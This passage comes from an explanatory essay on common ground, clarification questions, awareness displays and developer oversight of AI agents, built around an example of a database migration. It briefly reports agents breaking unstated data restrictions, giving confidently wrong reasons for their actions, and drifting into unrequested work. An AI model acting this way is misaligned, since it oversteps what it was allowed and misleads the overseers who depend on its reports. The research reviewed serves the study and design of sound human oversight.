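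By the usual definition of common knowledge, even reliable messages can't create it if their timing is uncertain. Gonczarowski and Moses (2023) point out in *Common Knowledge, Regained* that people leaving a video meeting would then have no common knowledge of anything new they heard in it, because the delay on the line varies. They propose a definition that doesn't require everyone to know at the same instant. When sending a message, the sender knows that the recipient, on receiving it, will know that the sender knew, and so on. A note that a carrier pigeon takes seven or eight hours to deliver can then become common knowledge if the pigeon is certain to arrive. So can a correction that waits until an agent's tool calls finish, if the software never loses it. A file that the agent may never open doesn't meet this condition, just as a note sent with the generals' messenger doesn't, because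 he may never arrive.

Clark and Marshall had already proposed that ordinary people avoid the endless list by relying on copresence. If Ann and Bob sit at a table with a candle between them, and both are looking at the candle and at each other, the scene gives each of them grounds for every level at once. Ann has to assume only that Bob is rational and is paying attention at the same time as she is. She could work out any level if she needed to.

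They considered whether people instead check only the first few levels. They thought this was probably not the normal method, because adults find the fourth level hard to follow and many twelve-year-olds struggle with the second, yet much younger children often refer to things successfully.

Partners who are not looking at the same thing can rely on what they have said to each other, or on what everyone in their community knows. Both require further assumptions, which can fail with an agent. Suppose an engineer told Claude Code on Monday to leave out closed accounts. When the engineer later mentions "the accounts we left out", they assume that the agent can still recall the instruction, but it may have dropped it when it compacted the conversation. Shared knowledge can fail too. Everyone in the company knows that invoices go out on Fridays, but an agent that writes fluently about accounting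 may seem to belong to that community without knowing this.

### From conversation to joint work

*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) applies Clark's ideas to teams at work. It calls an activity joint when people intend to produce something together and what each does depends on the others. Two researchers who write separate halves of a paper and combine them at the end are working in parallel rather than jointly.

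Joint work depends on what Klein and colleagues call the basic compact, a usually unspoken agreement to cooperate, give way on some of one's own goals, repair common ground when it fails, and tell the others before dropping out. In one example, Bob doesn't know the way home from a party and plans to follow Alice's car. If they have agreed on this directly, Alice will drive so that he can keep up. If a third person arranged it, neither can be sure what the other has agreed to, and when Bob takes a wrong turn, Alice may conclude that he now knows the way. Four members of the data team have only this kind of indirect arrangement with the agent, made through the engineer.

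Besides common ground, partners need to be able to predict and redirect one another. The agent is easier to redirect than to predict. Klein and colleagues also see a conflict between predictability and flexibility, because the more a machine adapts to its users, the more changes they have to keep up with.

They describe a breakdown that closely fits the database example. The support specialist believes that the agent has heard about the postponement. The agent hasn't, and it doesn't ask because it doesn't know there was anything to hear. The specialist takes the lack of questions as a sign that the agent knows. The specialist may then misread other evidence too, for instance by assuming that the agent's activity is only testing.

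Klein and colleagues describe a speaker who asked an assistant to send a colleague the "presentation" for a talk in Vienna. The speaker meant the slides and the handouts for an exercise, but the assistant sent only the slides. The colleague confirmed that the slides had arrived, and the two men discovered that the handouts were missing only the day before the flight. A recipient has to notice a message, take in its contents, understand it and act on it. Action is fairly good evidence that the recipient read the message, but delivery alone is poor evidence that they understood it.

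Klein and colleagues doubt that a rule about reporting back would have prevented the mistake, because the assistant saw nothing unclear to report. They think the speaker should have explained that the purpose was for the colleague to run the same session again. Telling the agent to "keep Friday's invoices working" would convey more than telling it to "postpone the move".

Automation can break common ground by discarding a person's instructions without clearly telling them. Klein and colleagues cite a simulator study by Sarter and Woods in which 18 experienced pilots entered altitude limits for a landing and then had to change the runway. The flight computer deleted the limits when it accepted the new runway, and the only sign was that two indications disappeared from the display. Four pilots never noticed or understood what had happened, and 12 of the other 14 could not correct it before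 the aircraft broke the limits. A coding agent that loses an instruction when it compacts a conversation could mislead its user in a similar way, though the pilots' error rate is not a good guide to how often that happens.

### Common ground and shared situation awareness

A team can have shared situation awareness without common ground, and vice versa. Two members may have the same correct picture without knowing that they share it. Or suppose the agent reports that last night's backup succeeded, the engineer accepts the report, and both proceed on that basis. The success of the backup is now part of their common ground, even if the backup failed. If it did fail, they have no shared awareness of the backup under the strict scoring of Saner and colleagues, which counts only accurate agreement.

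The two theories also lead to different fixes. A researcher concerned with situation awareness might give everyone a better display. Klein and colleagues describe a military exercise in which a large map, shared by the brigade commander and a staff member, showed a critical event. The commander saw the change but could not tell from the map whether the staff member had noticed it, so he pointed it out by radio.

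Carroll, Rosson and colleagues (2005) consider even common ground too narrow for complex, long-term work. They treat it as one of four parts of what they call activity awareness, along with communities of practice, social capital and human development.

### Can researchers measure it?

Common ground is hard to isolate in an experiment because people who share it also have the information itself. If the engineer and the agent coordinate well after Tuesday's call, the reason may be simply that each knows about the postponement, whether or not either knows that the other does. *Unconfounding Common Ground* sets out a stricter test, in which the experimenter keeps the information the same and varies only whether it is common ground.

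For the data team, an experimenter could give the engineer and the agent the same notes in every trial. In half the trials, they would receive the notes in a shared session. In the rest, each would receive the notes separately, with no sign that the other had them. The experimenter would then compare the two conditions to see whether the agent interprets "keep to the schedule" differently and whether the engineer is more likely to repeat the decision in one of them.

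Other critics doubt that the theory describes real work well. *Reconsidering Common Ground* reports difficulties applying Clark's account of conversation to a recording of camera-guided abdominal surgery. Koschmann later argued that Clark's model does not adequately explain how meaning develops from moment to moment, and questioned its use for studying mutual awareness at work. *Reconsidering Clark's Theory in CSCW*, on computer-supported cooperative work, responds that most such criticism concerns the parts of the theory about spoken conversation, and that Clark's broader model of joint action remains useful. Typed exchanges with an agent may suit the conversational part better than surgery does, since they come in separate turns and leave a complete record.

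### Can a machine share common ground?

Common ground involves mutual beliefs, and researchers disagree about whether a machine can have them. Klein and colleagues report that William Clancey argued in 2004 that true collaboration requires a kind of consciousness that lets someone have a personal project, and that he preferred to call software agents "assistants". Klein and colleagues kept the word "teamwork" because it could guide designers. But they wrote that no automation that existed or was foreseeable at the time could enter fully into the basic compact, and they compared the best they could imagine to a young child on a team.

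Halpern and Moses define knowledge in a way that does not require consciousness. They attribute it to the processors in a computer network based on the information each processor began with and the events it has observed since. Geib, George and colleagues (2022), in *An Integrated Architecture for Common Ground in Collaboration*, take a similarly practical view, treating common ground as information that is public within the team and sufficient to guide its work. In their search-and-rescue example, one player asks for someone to move a victim and another picks the victim up. A software assistant can then treat the fact that the second player is carrying out the request as common ground, and say where the victim should go. Their program was a proof of concept with worked examples, and they did not measure whether it improved team performance.

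*Improving Common Ground in Human-Machine Teaming* calls grounding with systems of that period "one-sided and fixed", since the person usually did almost all of it and the machine did not adapt to what the person knew. A language model can now acknowledge a message, ask a question and explain its interpretation, so its side of the exchange looks much more like a person's.

The data team needs to know what it can expect after an agent replies "Understood". A colleague who says this will usually remember the decision the next day and object if a later instruction conflicts with it. An agent might change the records back exactly as the engineer asked, yet in a new session on Wednesday neither remember the decision nor object to a conflicting instruction. An experimenter could look for this difference by moving the invoice run to Thursday morning and announcing the change in the shared session.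 An agent that only follows the earlier instruction would still aim to finish by noon, while one that also uses the reason behind it would finish before the invoices go out or warn the engineer that it can't.

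## Do language models do their share of building common ground?

In early measurements, language models left most of the grounding to people. A grounding act is a remark that checks or shows understanding. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) counted three kinds: clarification questions, which check what the partner meant; follow-up questions, which ask for more about what the partner said; and bare acknowledgements, such as "I see".

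Researchers took 300 written conversations in which one person taught English, gave emotional support or asked for a donation to charity. For each message by the teacher, supporter or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation up to that point and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then labelled the grounding acts in both the human and GPT-3.5 messages. In one lesson, a student described being the leader of the class, something like a president or mayor. The teacher asked, "Oh, like a head girl?" GPT-3.5 replied that leading a class was a big responsibility.

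On average, the model's messages were 77.5% less likely than the people's to contain a grounding act. In the emotional-support conversations, 28% of the human supporters' messages were follow-up questions and 3% were clarification questions. Of the model's messages, 11% were follow-up questions and none were clarification questions. The model also tended to ask at different points than people did. Shaikh and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For follow-up questions, kappa between the model and the people averaged 0.11. People agreed with one another only moderately, at about 0.38 across the three acts, so there was often more than one reasonable reply.

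In that study the model stood in for a person. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied people using chatbots for their own purposes. They compared logs of real conversations between people and OpenAI's models with conversations in which a person played the assistant.

They report that models were three times less likely than humans to ask for clarification. The humans in this comparison are the models' own users, who asked in 6% of their messages, while the models asked in 2%. People who played the assistant also asked for clarification in only 2% of their messages, so the figure is weak evidence that models ask less than a human assistant would. The evidence on follow-up questions is stronger. Users asked about 16 times as many as the models did, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. The models gave more than the user had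 asked for in 45% of their messages, compared with 5% for the human assistants. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their messages to a model and 3% of their messages to a person, though differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap.

### A puzzle with and without a shared view

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) used a puzzle in which misunderstandings lead to visible mistakes, whereas a count of questions does not show whether two partners understand each other. An instructor sees a pattern of four tiles. A builder, who cannot see the pattern, has to recreate it from typed messages by choosing from 24 tiles, many of them similar.

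Forty people each solved a practice puzzle and four more puzzles with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Half of them instructed the model, and half built from the model's instructions. In each role, ten people worked with a shared view, in which the instructor received a picture of the builder's work whenever the builder sent a message. The other ten in each role could communicate only in words. Each puzzle used the same four tiles in a new arrangement, so pairs could benefit from agreeing on short names for them.

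Poelitz and colleagues took their expectations from earlier experiments on human pairs, chiefly one by Gergle and colleagues in 2013, and did not test pairs of people themselves. The pairs in those experiments became more efficient with practice. When they lost the shared view, they compensated by describing things in more detail and checking more often.

With GPT-4.1, pairs produced significantly more exact solutions when they had the shared view, as human pairs would. But success did not improve over the four puzzles in either condition. Pairs most needed to build common ground when they lacked the shared view, but they used about as many words as with it and made fewer clarifications and repairs (corrections of a misunderstanding). Human pairs would have made more.

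Two exchanges in the logs may explain this. In one session without a shared view, the model told a person where to put a tile, and the person asked, "is that right?" The model replied, "I can't see your current progress", and moved on to the next tile instead of asking the person to describe the board. In another session, a person told the model to rotate a tile by 90 degrees, then had to repeat the instruction for the same tile in the next puzzle. Poelitz and colleagues suspect that people asked fewer questions over time because the model did not build on those questions.

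People also adapted to the model's language more than it adapted to theirs. When the model was the builder, it referred to tiles by ID numbers that only it could see. Some people used these numbers in their own instructions, such as "put ID0 on 0,0", although they then had to remember which number belonged to which tile. The model kept repeating "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" long after "the checkerboard" would have been enough.

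GPT-4.1 is an old model, and Poelitz and colleagues warn that other models, prompts or interfaces may give different results. The groups were also small.

### What has changed with newer models

The best models of late 2026 are good at asking questions when someone tells them to. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built from software jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request and must question a simulated client before it writes any code. It then answers questions about what the client wants and, in a separate run, builds the software. On those questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 84.3%. GPT-6 Astra also did best at building the software, passing every test in 67 of the 100 tasks.

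The simulated client corrected agents that had misread a requirement, so these scores suggest that current models can use a correction within the same conversation. The test does not show whether they carry the correction over to the next job, which GPT-4.1 failed to do. The client was also unusually helpful, because a second program checked each of its answers before the agent saw it.

Agents ask for clarification much less when they have to decide for themselves whether to ask. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 48 computer tasks for *AM-Bench*, each in one complete version and six versions that left the goal, context or constraints ambiguous or missing. They ran five 2026 models in four harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools. Agents asked for clarification in only about 10% of the unclear runs in three of the harnesses, and in 27% in the fourth. A team's choice of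 harness can therefore matter more than its choice of model.

Missing constraints caused the most deceptive failures. When the request omitted a restriction, such as which data the agent must not open, agents finished the task about as often as with complete instructions, but broke the restriction every time they finished. Those agents had no way to know they should ask about the rule, but even when the instructions contained an ambiguous version of it, agents complied in only 47% of runs. Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have increased success: by 24 percentage points when the goal was missing and by about 3 when the constraints were missing or ambiguous. In the database example, an agent with no clear goal would probably stop and ask, whereas one without the instruction about closed accounts would convert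 them and report that it had finished.

Models also differ in whether and when they ask the user questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports tests of three somewhat older models, each given a tool for questioning the user and run through 100 sessions on incomplete tasks. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through its actions, and Claude asked halfway through. By then, an agent may have done a lot of work based on a guess.

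Agents show a similar pattern in research tasks outside software. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed details such as the time period or a technical term from research questions, then gave the questions to three agents, one using GPT-5.4, that search the literature and write reports. Most often the agents showed no sign of noticing the omission, and when they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and continued. The resulting reports fitted the original questions less well, but their citations were as sound as those in reports on the full questions, so checking the sources would not have revealed the problem.

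In everyday use, Claude Code does stop to ask users questions. Anthropic found in early 2026 that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It offered the user a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and clarified a vague or incomplete request in only 13%. Anthropic cautions that some of the questions may be unnecessary and that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

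Language models are still weak at adopting a partner's terms. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* that two models could settle on shared expressions with each other, but a model and a person did not. They attribute this to the models' insensitivity to message length. A person who has typed a long description twice wants a shorter one, but a model doesn't have that reason to shorten it.

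### Why models answer instead of asking

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found that language models often identified a question as ambiguous when asked to judge it, but overwhelmingly answered such questions directly when given them without that prompt. They were even less likely to ask for clarification when supplied with retrieved documents. This is a concern for agents, which spend much of their time retrieving documents.

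Training is one likely cause. In their first study, Shaikh and colleagues trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, in two stages. The first stage, imitating good replies, had no clear effect on how well the model's grounding acts matched people's. The second taught the model to favour the better reply in each of many pairs, and the longer it lasted, the less the model's grounding acts matched people's. Questions appeared in 13.8% of the preferred replies and 18.4% of the rejected ones, which would push the model to ask fewer. Someone comparing a reply that gives an answer with one that only asks a question never sees the better answer that the question might have led to two messages later.

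In *Dialogue is the Plan*, İnan, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) also blame the way developers build and test agents. An agent typically plans by itself and uses language to report the result, and most tests reward it for finishing the task. In their example, two agents agree to schedule a meeting for 2 PM without establishing whose time zone they mean. They want developers to make asking a question one of the actions an agent can choose while planning. They argue for this design but don't test it in an experiment.

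Telling a model to ask more questions worked poorly in the early studies. With such an instruction, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 42% of its emotional-support messages, compared with 28% for humans, and its clarification questions still came at the wrong points. In 2025, Shaikh and colleagues instead trained a small model to predict, from a user's first message, whether the user would later have to clear something up, and told the chatbot to ask only in those cases. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's score to 54% on a test of when to ask, where unaided models averaged 23%. However, the same kind of predictor had selected the test questions, which probably favoured the method.

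Developers can also train the model itself. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks. Poelitz and colleagues cite CollabLLM, a 2025 project by Wu and colleagues, as evidence that people and models work together better when developers adapt the models to do more grounding. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) describes training models to form shared terms, using examples of people shortening their expressions as a conversation goes on. The models improved significantly but remained below human level.

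### When is a question worth asking?

If an agent asks an engineer a question every few minutes, the engineer might as well do the work alone. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examines conversations in which one person instructs another in a building task. The human builders rarely asked about ambiguous references and preferred to act on a guess, though this sometimes made clarification necessary later. Clark and Brennan's principle of least collaborative effort implies that guessing is sensible when a mistake is easy to repair.

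Jokinen and Traum (2026), in *Computational Models of Conversational Grounding*, describe this as a trade-off between mutual understanding and the effort of reaching it. In a simple version of the calculation, an agent should ask if the chance of a wrong guess, multiplied by the time needed to repair it, exceeds the time the question takes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent has misread "hold off on the move", and restoring the records would take three hours. Guessing would lose 18 minutes on average, so a question that takes the engineer two minutes is worthwhile. If the agent has a 50% chance of choosing a name the engineer dislikes for a temporary table, and renaming it takes one minute, guessing would lose only 30 seconds on average. The agent should therefore guess the name, even though it is far less certain about the name than about the move.

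*CONTRA* (2026) applies a related test to programming. It writes programs based on different possible answers to a question, and keeps the question only if the programs behave differently. With four coding agents, it balanced asking necessary questions against avoiding needless ones better than the other methods compared. When the model chose which questions to ask, it missed many necessary ones, while an older method asked too many. But running the programs cannot reveal every important difference, such as whether the support specialist has the authority to halt the work.

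Asking early makes repairs easier and lets a person answer several questions at once. In the Upwork conversations that Li and colleagues studied, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. The rest came up later. Some information does not exist when the work begins, so the agent could not have learned on Monday that the team would postpone the move on Tuesday.

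## How can people see what an agent is doing while it works?

Once the team has postponed the move, somebody has to notice that the agent is still converting records. In an office, a colleague might happen to walk past a screen and mention the invoices. People who work together over a network lose most of these chances. Designers of groupware (software for working together, such as shared whiteboards and document editors) have tried for decades to restore them.

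Dourish and Bellotti defined awareness as "an understanding of the activities of others" that provides a context for one's own. *An Exploratory Study on How AI Awareness Impacts Human-AI Design Collaboration* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adopts this definition. *A Descriptive Framework of Workspace Awareness for Real-Time Groupware* (Gutwin and Greenberg, 2001) narrows it to workspace awareness, the up-to-the-moment understanding of how another person is interacting with a shared workspace, and treats this as a special case of situation awareness.

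People gain workspace awareness by watching one another's bodies, seeing objects change and hearing what others say. When an aircraft's captain reaches across the cockpit to lower the landing gear, the first officer sees the movement and knows what happened. In an air traffic control centre that Gutwin and Greenberg observed, the departures controller could not watch everything the arrivals controller did, but could see aircraft change from "approaching" to "landed" on a display. An agent has no body to watch, so its teammates can see only the objects it changes and the text it writes, and only if the software shows them.

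Gutwin and Greenberg organize what people keep track of into simple questions about the present and the past. The last column below lists a possible way for software to show the answer to each question for the agent in the database example.

| Question | Elements in the framework | Possible display for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who is here? | Presence, identity, authorship | A presence marker for each running session, and the session's name on every change |
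| What are they doing? | Action, intention, artifact | A status line naming the table and batch, next to a plan with the current step highlighted |
| Where are they working? | Location, gaze, view, reach | A live cursor on the records the agent is changing, and a list of everything it has permission to change |
| How did this come about? | Action history, artifact history | A version history of the tables and the conversion program |
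| When did it happen? | Event history | The times in an activity feed |
| Who was here? | Presence history | The start and end time of each session |
| Where have they been? | Location history | A list of the tables and files the agent opened |
| What have they been doing? | Action history | The activity feed, with changed records marked |

*A Framework for Asynchronous Change Awareness* (Tam and Greenberg, 2004) extends the earlier framework to people who come back later and must inspect the document to work out what changed. An engineer who opens the database after a night of agent work is in this position, and will learn more from marked changes and a version history than from a live cursor.

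Some elements fit agents badly. Agents have no gaze to follow, because they read the text that their tools return. A cursor can mislead people about where an agent is working, since the agent may search hundreds of files with one command or run several subagents at once. Reach matters more for agents than for people sharing a physical workspace, because an agent that is editing one database table may have permission to delete all the others.

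People working with agents also need a display that human teams never needed, showing what is in the agent's context window. It could show whether the instruction about closed accounts is still there after the last compaction. A teammate who saw nothing in the window newer than Monday's request would know that the agent had not heard about the postponement. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) proposes showing developers an agent's memory and how long it has been running. One developer interviewed for the paper had found that after 30 minutes to an hour, an agent began doing things nobody had asked for. Such a display would have limits, because a model can fail to act on a decision that is in its window.

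### Showing reasons and forecasts

Gutwin and Greenberg left the future out of their framework because software can record what people have done but would have to infer what they will do next. An agent can at least state its plan. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency* (2014), by Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory, describes three levels of information, modelled on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, that an agent can give the people who work with it.

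Level 1 covers the agent's goals and current actions. In the example, the display would show that the agent is converting records 40,001 to 41,000 as part of the move. Level 2 adds its reasoning, such as using small batches because a large one failed on the copy. Level 3 adds the outcome it expects and how uncertain it is, for example that it will finish on Wednesday evening unless some old address fields cause errors. The support specialist would have little use for the batch number or the reason for the batch size, but would see from the forecast that Friday's invoices were at risk.

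Mercado and colleagues tested these levels in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), an experiment in which people directed unmanned vehicles and a software agent recommended plans. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three transparency levels. In three of every eight missions, the agent's recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions. People performed better as transparency increased, and their workload and response times did not rise. The database agent made the same kind of error, but the participants judged only one mission's plans at a time, whereas a language-model agent can produce pages of reasoning while its user is away.

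Level 2 is useful only if the reasons are accurate. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that about 10% of the time, an agent gave a wrong reason for its actions in a very confident tone.

### Following an agent in the background

In *Sidekick*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied people who do other work while an agent operates programs on a computer. They first surveyed 15 users of generative AI tools and interviewed three specialists. Some users kept switching windows to check on progress. Others came back long after an agent had finished or got stuck, then had to scroll through its messages to find out what had happened.

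The program Sidekick keeps a small window on top of the user's other work, showing a one-sentence status, a screenshot and a colour. A second model compares the screen before and after each action. If the result does not match the user's request or the agent's current subgoal, the program counts an error. The window turns yellow after more than three errors in a row, orange after more than six, and red after more than eight, at which point the agent pauses. When the user returns, Sidekick replays the main actions with a spoken summary.

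Thirty people answered arithmetic questions while an agent filled in a spreadsheet. They did better overall with Sidekick than when they worked alone, read the agent's messages in an ordinary chat, or saw its status as text in a small window. The spreadsheet work improved, and the arithmetic did not get worse. The small window also kept the agent's status in view, so visibility alone cannot explain the result. The experiment does not show whether the colours, the screenshots or the replay made the difference.

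Sidekick's colours would not have helped the data team on Tuesday. The window would have stayed green because every batch matched what the engineer had asked for on Monday. A display that compares an agent's work with its instructions can show when the agent follows them poorly, but not when they are out of date.

Showing agents' activity next to the work it concerns can also reduce the effort of following them. *DocuTeam* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) presents an editor in which several agents discuss a document, with a preview of each discussion beside the relevant passage. Twenty people improved event plans using both this editor and a version with the discussions in a side panel. With DocuTeam, they sent 46% fewer messages to steer the agents and made 39% more changes to the document. Independent raters judged the resulting plans more novel, relevant and specific. Mental workload did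 not differ significantly; participants said they had more information to take in but less to manage. Unlike the agents in the side panel version, DocuTeam's agents also started discussions themselves, so the placement of the previews may account for only part of the gain.

Taking part in an agent's work is more tiring than glancing at its status. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu et al., 2024) cites an experiment by He and colleagues in which people who got involved while an agent carried out a plan greatly improved its performance, but had to put in a lot of mental effort.

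### Working in the same place at the same time

*When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines what people do when they can see an agent's work and join in. The researchers built an agent for Figma, a program for designing screens and web pages, that carried out each operation visibly on the canvas while a small character marked its position. The ten professional designers who tried it could anticipate its next steps and spot misunderstandings early, and some collected material for the next section while it worked. One said, "I just see it creating a button, and I know what's happening."

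The agent had much less information about the designers. It detected changes to the canvas but not who made them, so it lacked what Gutwin and Greenberg call awareness of authorship. As a result, it sometimes misread or undid a designer's edit, and designers who experienced this stopped intervening.

Son and colleagues then built CLEO, which distinguishes the user's changes from its own and revises its plan if the user's changes conflict with that plan or point in a new direction. Twelve other designers used CLEO for two tasks, making 255 requests in all. The next day, they watched recordings of their sessions and explained what they had done. The percentages below add up to more than 100% because a designer could do several of these things during one request.

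| What designers did while the agent worked | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| Watched it | 70% |
| Left it alone and did something else | 69% |
| Worked on the canvas alongside it | 34% |
| Gave it new instructions | 27% |
| Stopped it | 7% |

In 30% of requests, the designer never watched the agent. Designers who did not yet know what it could do often watched from start to finish. Designers most often stepped in because the quality of the agent's work dropped or because they had a new task for it, each in 15% of requests. Some interventions were not prompted by mistakes, such as when a half-finished design gave someone an idea, so people would still have reasons to watch a more accurate agent. The study had no comparison group, and its tasks lasted 30 to 40 minutes, so it is weak evidence of how often people would check a job that runs overnight.

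Cheng and colleagues tested whether it helps to give an AI information about what a designer is doing. They used a Wizard-of-Oz experiment, in which hidden people do part of what participants believe a machine is doing. Twenty designers each developed product ideas on a digital canvas while talking to GPT-4 Turbo under two conditions. In one, every 60 to 90 seconds, an experimenter judged what the designer was doing and sent the model a description with a picture of the canvas. In the other, the model received prompts without this information.

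Cheng and colleagues analysed 14 participants, excluding three who did not follow the set steps and three who typed much of what they were meant to speak. When the AI was aware of their work, these designers spoke to it more often (27 times on average, compared with 21) and for less time per turn (10 seconds, compared with 14). In interviews, designers said the aware AI followed their thinking, while the other one pursued its own ideas and left them to work out the connection. This suggests that they had less to explain to the aware AI. But Cheng and colleagues did not compare the quality of the designs. They also used a person to judge what each designer was doing, and software might do this less well.

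A plan that a person and an agent can both edit gives each some awareness of the other. In Cocoa, which Feng and colleagues built for scientists, the agent writes its plan as a list of steps inside the project document. The researcher can change the steps, assign each one to the agent or to themselves, and revise the remaining steps after seeing the first results. In a laboratory test, 16 researchers could steer the agent better with Cocoa than through a chat, and found Cocoa no harder to use. Seven researchers then used it in their own projects for a week, and valued being able to state who would do what.

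In a longer field study, *Working Through Representation*, Chen, Ling and colleagues (2026) gave seven experienced agent users such a workspace, a canvas for arranging notes, questions and results, and followed them for three months. At first, the canvas was not connected to the agents they normally used, so participants had to move material to their other tools and agents by hand. Once it was connected, the agents could use its contents to guide changes to files elsewhere. The data team would face the same problem if it used a project board that the agent could not read. The agent would continue the conversion even after someone moved it to "next week" on the board.

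### How developers oversee agents in practice

Developers can watch an agent's every step, but the ones Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed seldom did. The researchers spoke to 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. They found four forms of oversight:

- **Control in advance:** developers write standing instructions, limit what an agent may do and list the things it must never delete.
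- **Joint planning:** developer and agent draft a plan together and split the task into small parts.
- **Live monitoring:** the developer reads the agent's actions or reasoning during the work and steps in if necessary.
- **Later review:** the developer inspects the finished code or runs tests on it.

Most of the 17 developers never looked at an agent's reasoning on their own initiative. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the small tasks finished quickly and were easy to check afterwards. Developers who noticed trouble often relied on indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. One found that correcting an agent midway did not get it back on track, and preferred to stop it and start again with a better prompt.

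They discussed review more than any other form, and they took shortcuts there too. They assumed the agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed summaries, and trusted the agent on subjects they did not know.

A year later, agents could work alone for longer. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers and asked them to draw diagrams of how they supervise agents. The developers distinguished monitoring from waiting. While they waited, some planned a task for another agent and others watched YouTube. One would read the agent's output for a bit, do something else, then look again and stop the agent if something was badly wrong.

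Park and colleagues also analysed 102 discussions on Reddit. In a first sample of 30, they marked 1,114 passages about supervision, of which 366 concerned review, 204 planning and only 73 monitoring. These counts measure what developers write about, which may differ from how they spend their time. Some developers said that a detailed plan let them leave agents running for days. Planning can replace much of the monitoring while the plan remains right, but the engineer's plan was no longer right after Tuesday morning.

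Both studies cover software development, where tests and version histories make it fairly easy to review work later. But once a recruiter's agent has written to candidates, the recruiter cannot check the messages before they go out or take them back.

### When the agent works faster than people can read

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites interviews by Lyu and colleagues in which one practitioner went from producing a few hundred lines of code a week to between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting agents. A careful reviewer reading 300 lines an hour would need 50 hours to read 15,000 lines. The case study also cites an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which agents helped people complete a first task but left them understanding the code less well. Most of their advantage disappeared when they later had to extend the code without an agent.

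Gutwin and Greenberg contrasted fighter pilots, who face more information than they can absorb, with groupware users, who get too little. An agent's teammates can have both problems at once. For example, the activity feed may list 40 batches and thousands of commands but nothing about invoices.

Summarising the feed at different levels of detail would help. Son and colleagues propose showing individual operations when the stakes are high and grouping them into milestones when people mainly want speed. They also suggest that an agent pause between operations when the user's cursor approaches something it is working on. For the data team, a good milestone view might show the number of records converted, the expected finishing time and the programs that can still read the data. The agent could fill in the first two itself, but someone would need to tell it about the invoicing program for the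 third. Designers who want to show people the consequences of an agent's work therefore need to give the agent some of the team's knowledge first.

### Does a cursor make an agent seem too human?

Names, cursors and moving characters come from software in which each marker represented a person. In *Human-AI Writing as Distributed Cognition*, Yukita, Miller and Mackenzie (2025) review 28 works on collaborative writing and argue against applying human group awareness directly to AI. Human co-writers benefit from knowing one another's motives, moods and preferred ways of working. Yukita and colleagues consider it excessive anthropomorphism to present an AI system as having such traits, because it gives people false expectations of a tool that cannot be held accountable for what it writes. They would prefer the software to ask writers what help they want before they delegate anything.

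The objection is strongest when a marker implies an ability the agent lacks. If the software for Tuesday's call had listed the agent among the participants, the other five could reasonably have thought it had heard the decision. The objection is much weaker against a version history or a list of permissions, which describe the work and what the agent can do to it without suggesting a personality.

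Yukita and colleagues did not test whether cursors or characters mislead people. The designers in Son and colleagues' study said they felt they were working with the agent, but they could also talk to it and watch each step, so the character may have contributed little to that feeling. Four of the 12 designers who used CLEO wanted to direct the agent by moving the character around the canvas, either placing it beside an element to draw the agent's attention there or dragging it away to make the agent work elsewhere. They could do this just as well with a plain coloured frame.

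## Should an agent volunteer information or wait to be asked?

A display helps only the people who look at it, so a teammate has to send a message to reach anyone else. Researchers who study teams call it pushing when a member passes on information unasked, as when a support specialist messages the agent about Friday's invoices. They call it pulling when a member asks for information, as when an engineer asks the agent how many records it has converted.

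Someone who asks for information wants the answer and is ready to read it, so little attention is wasted. But people can ask only about things they suspect they don't know. On Monday the specialist had no reason to ask whether anyone was about to change the format of the customer records, and the agent had no reason to ask about the postponement on Tuesday. Volunteering information can fill such gaps, but it also interrupts people who already know it or don't need it.

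### The duty to tell a partner

Some messages seem to be part of what it means to do something together. Cohen and Levesque (1991) point out in *Teamwork* that ordinary traffic is coordinated because drivers obey the same signs, but nobody would call it teamwork. Drivers who agree to travel in convoy act more like a single agent with goals of its own.

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) uses a convoy, much like Bob following Alice's car home, to show why it is not enough for each driver to intend to do their part. With only those intentions, a leader who realises that they don't know where the follower lives could speed away without a signal, and a follower who recognises the road could pull over to enjoy the scenery. Even if neither happens, the follower may see the leader turn, wrongly conclude that the leader has given up, and make other plans.

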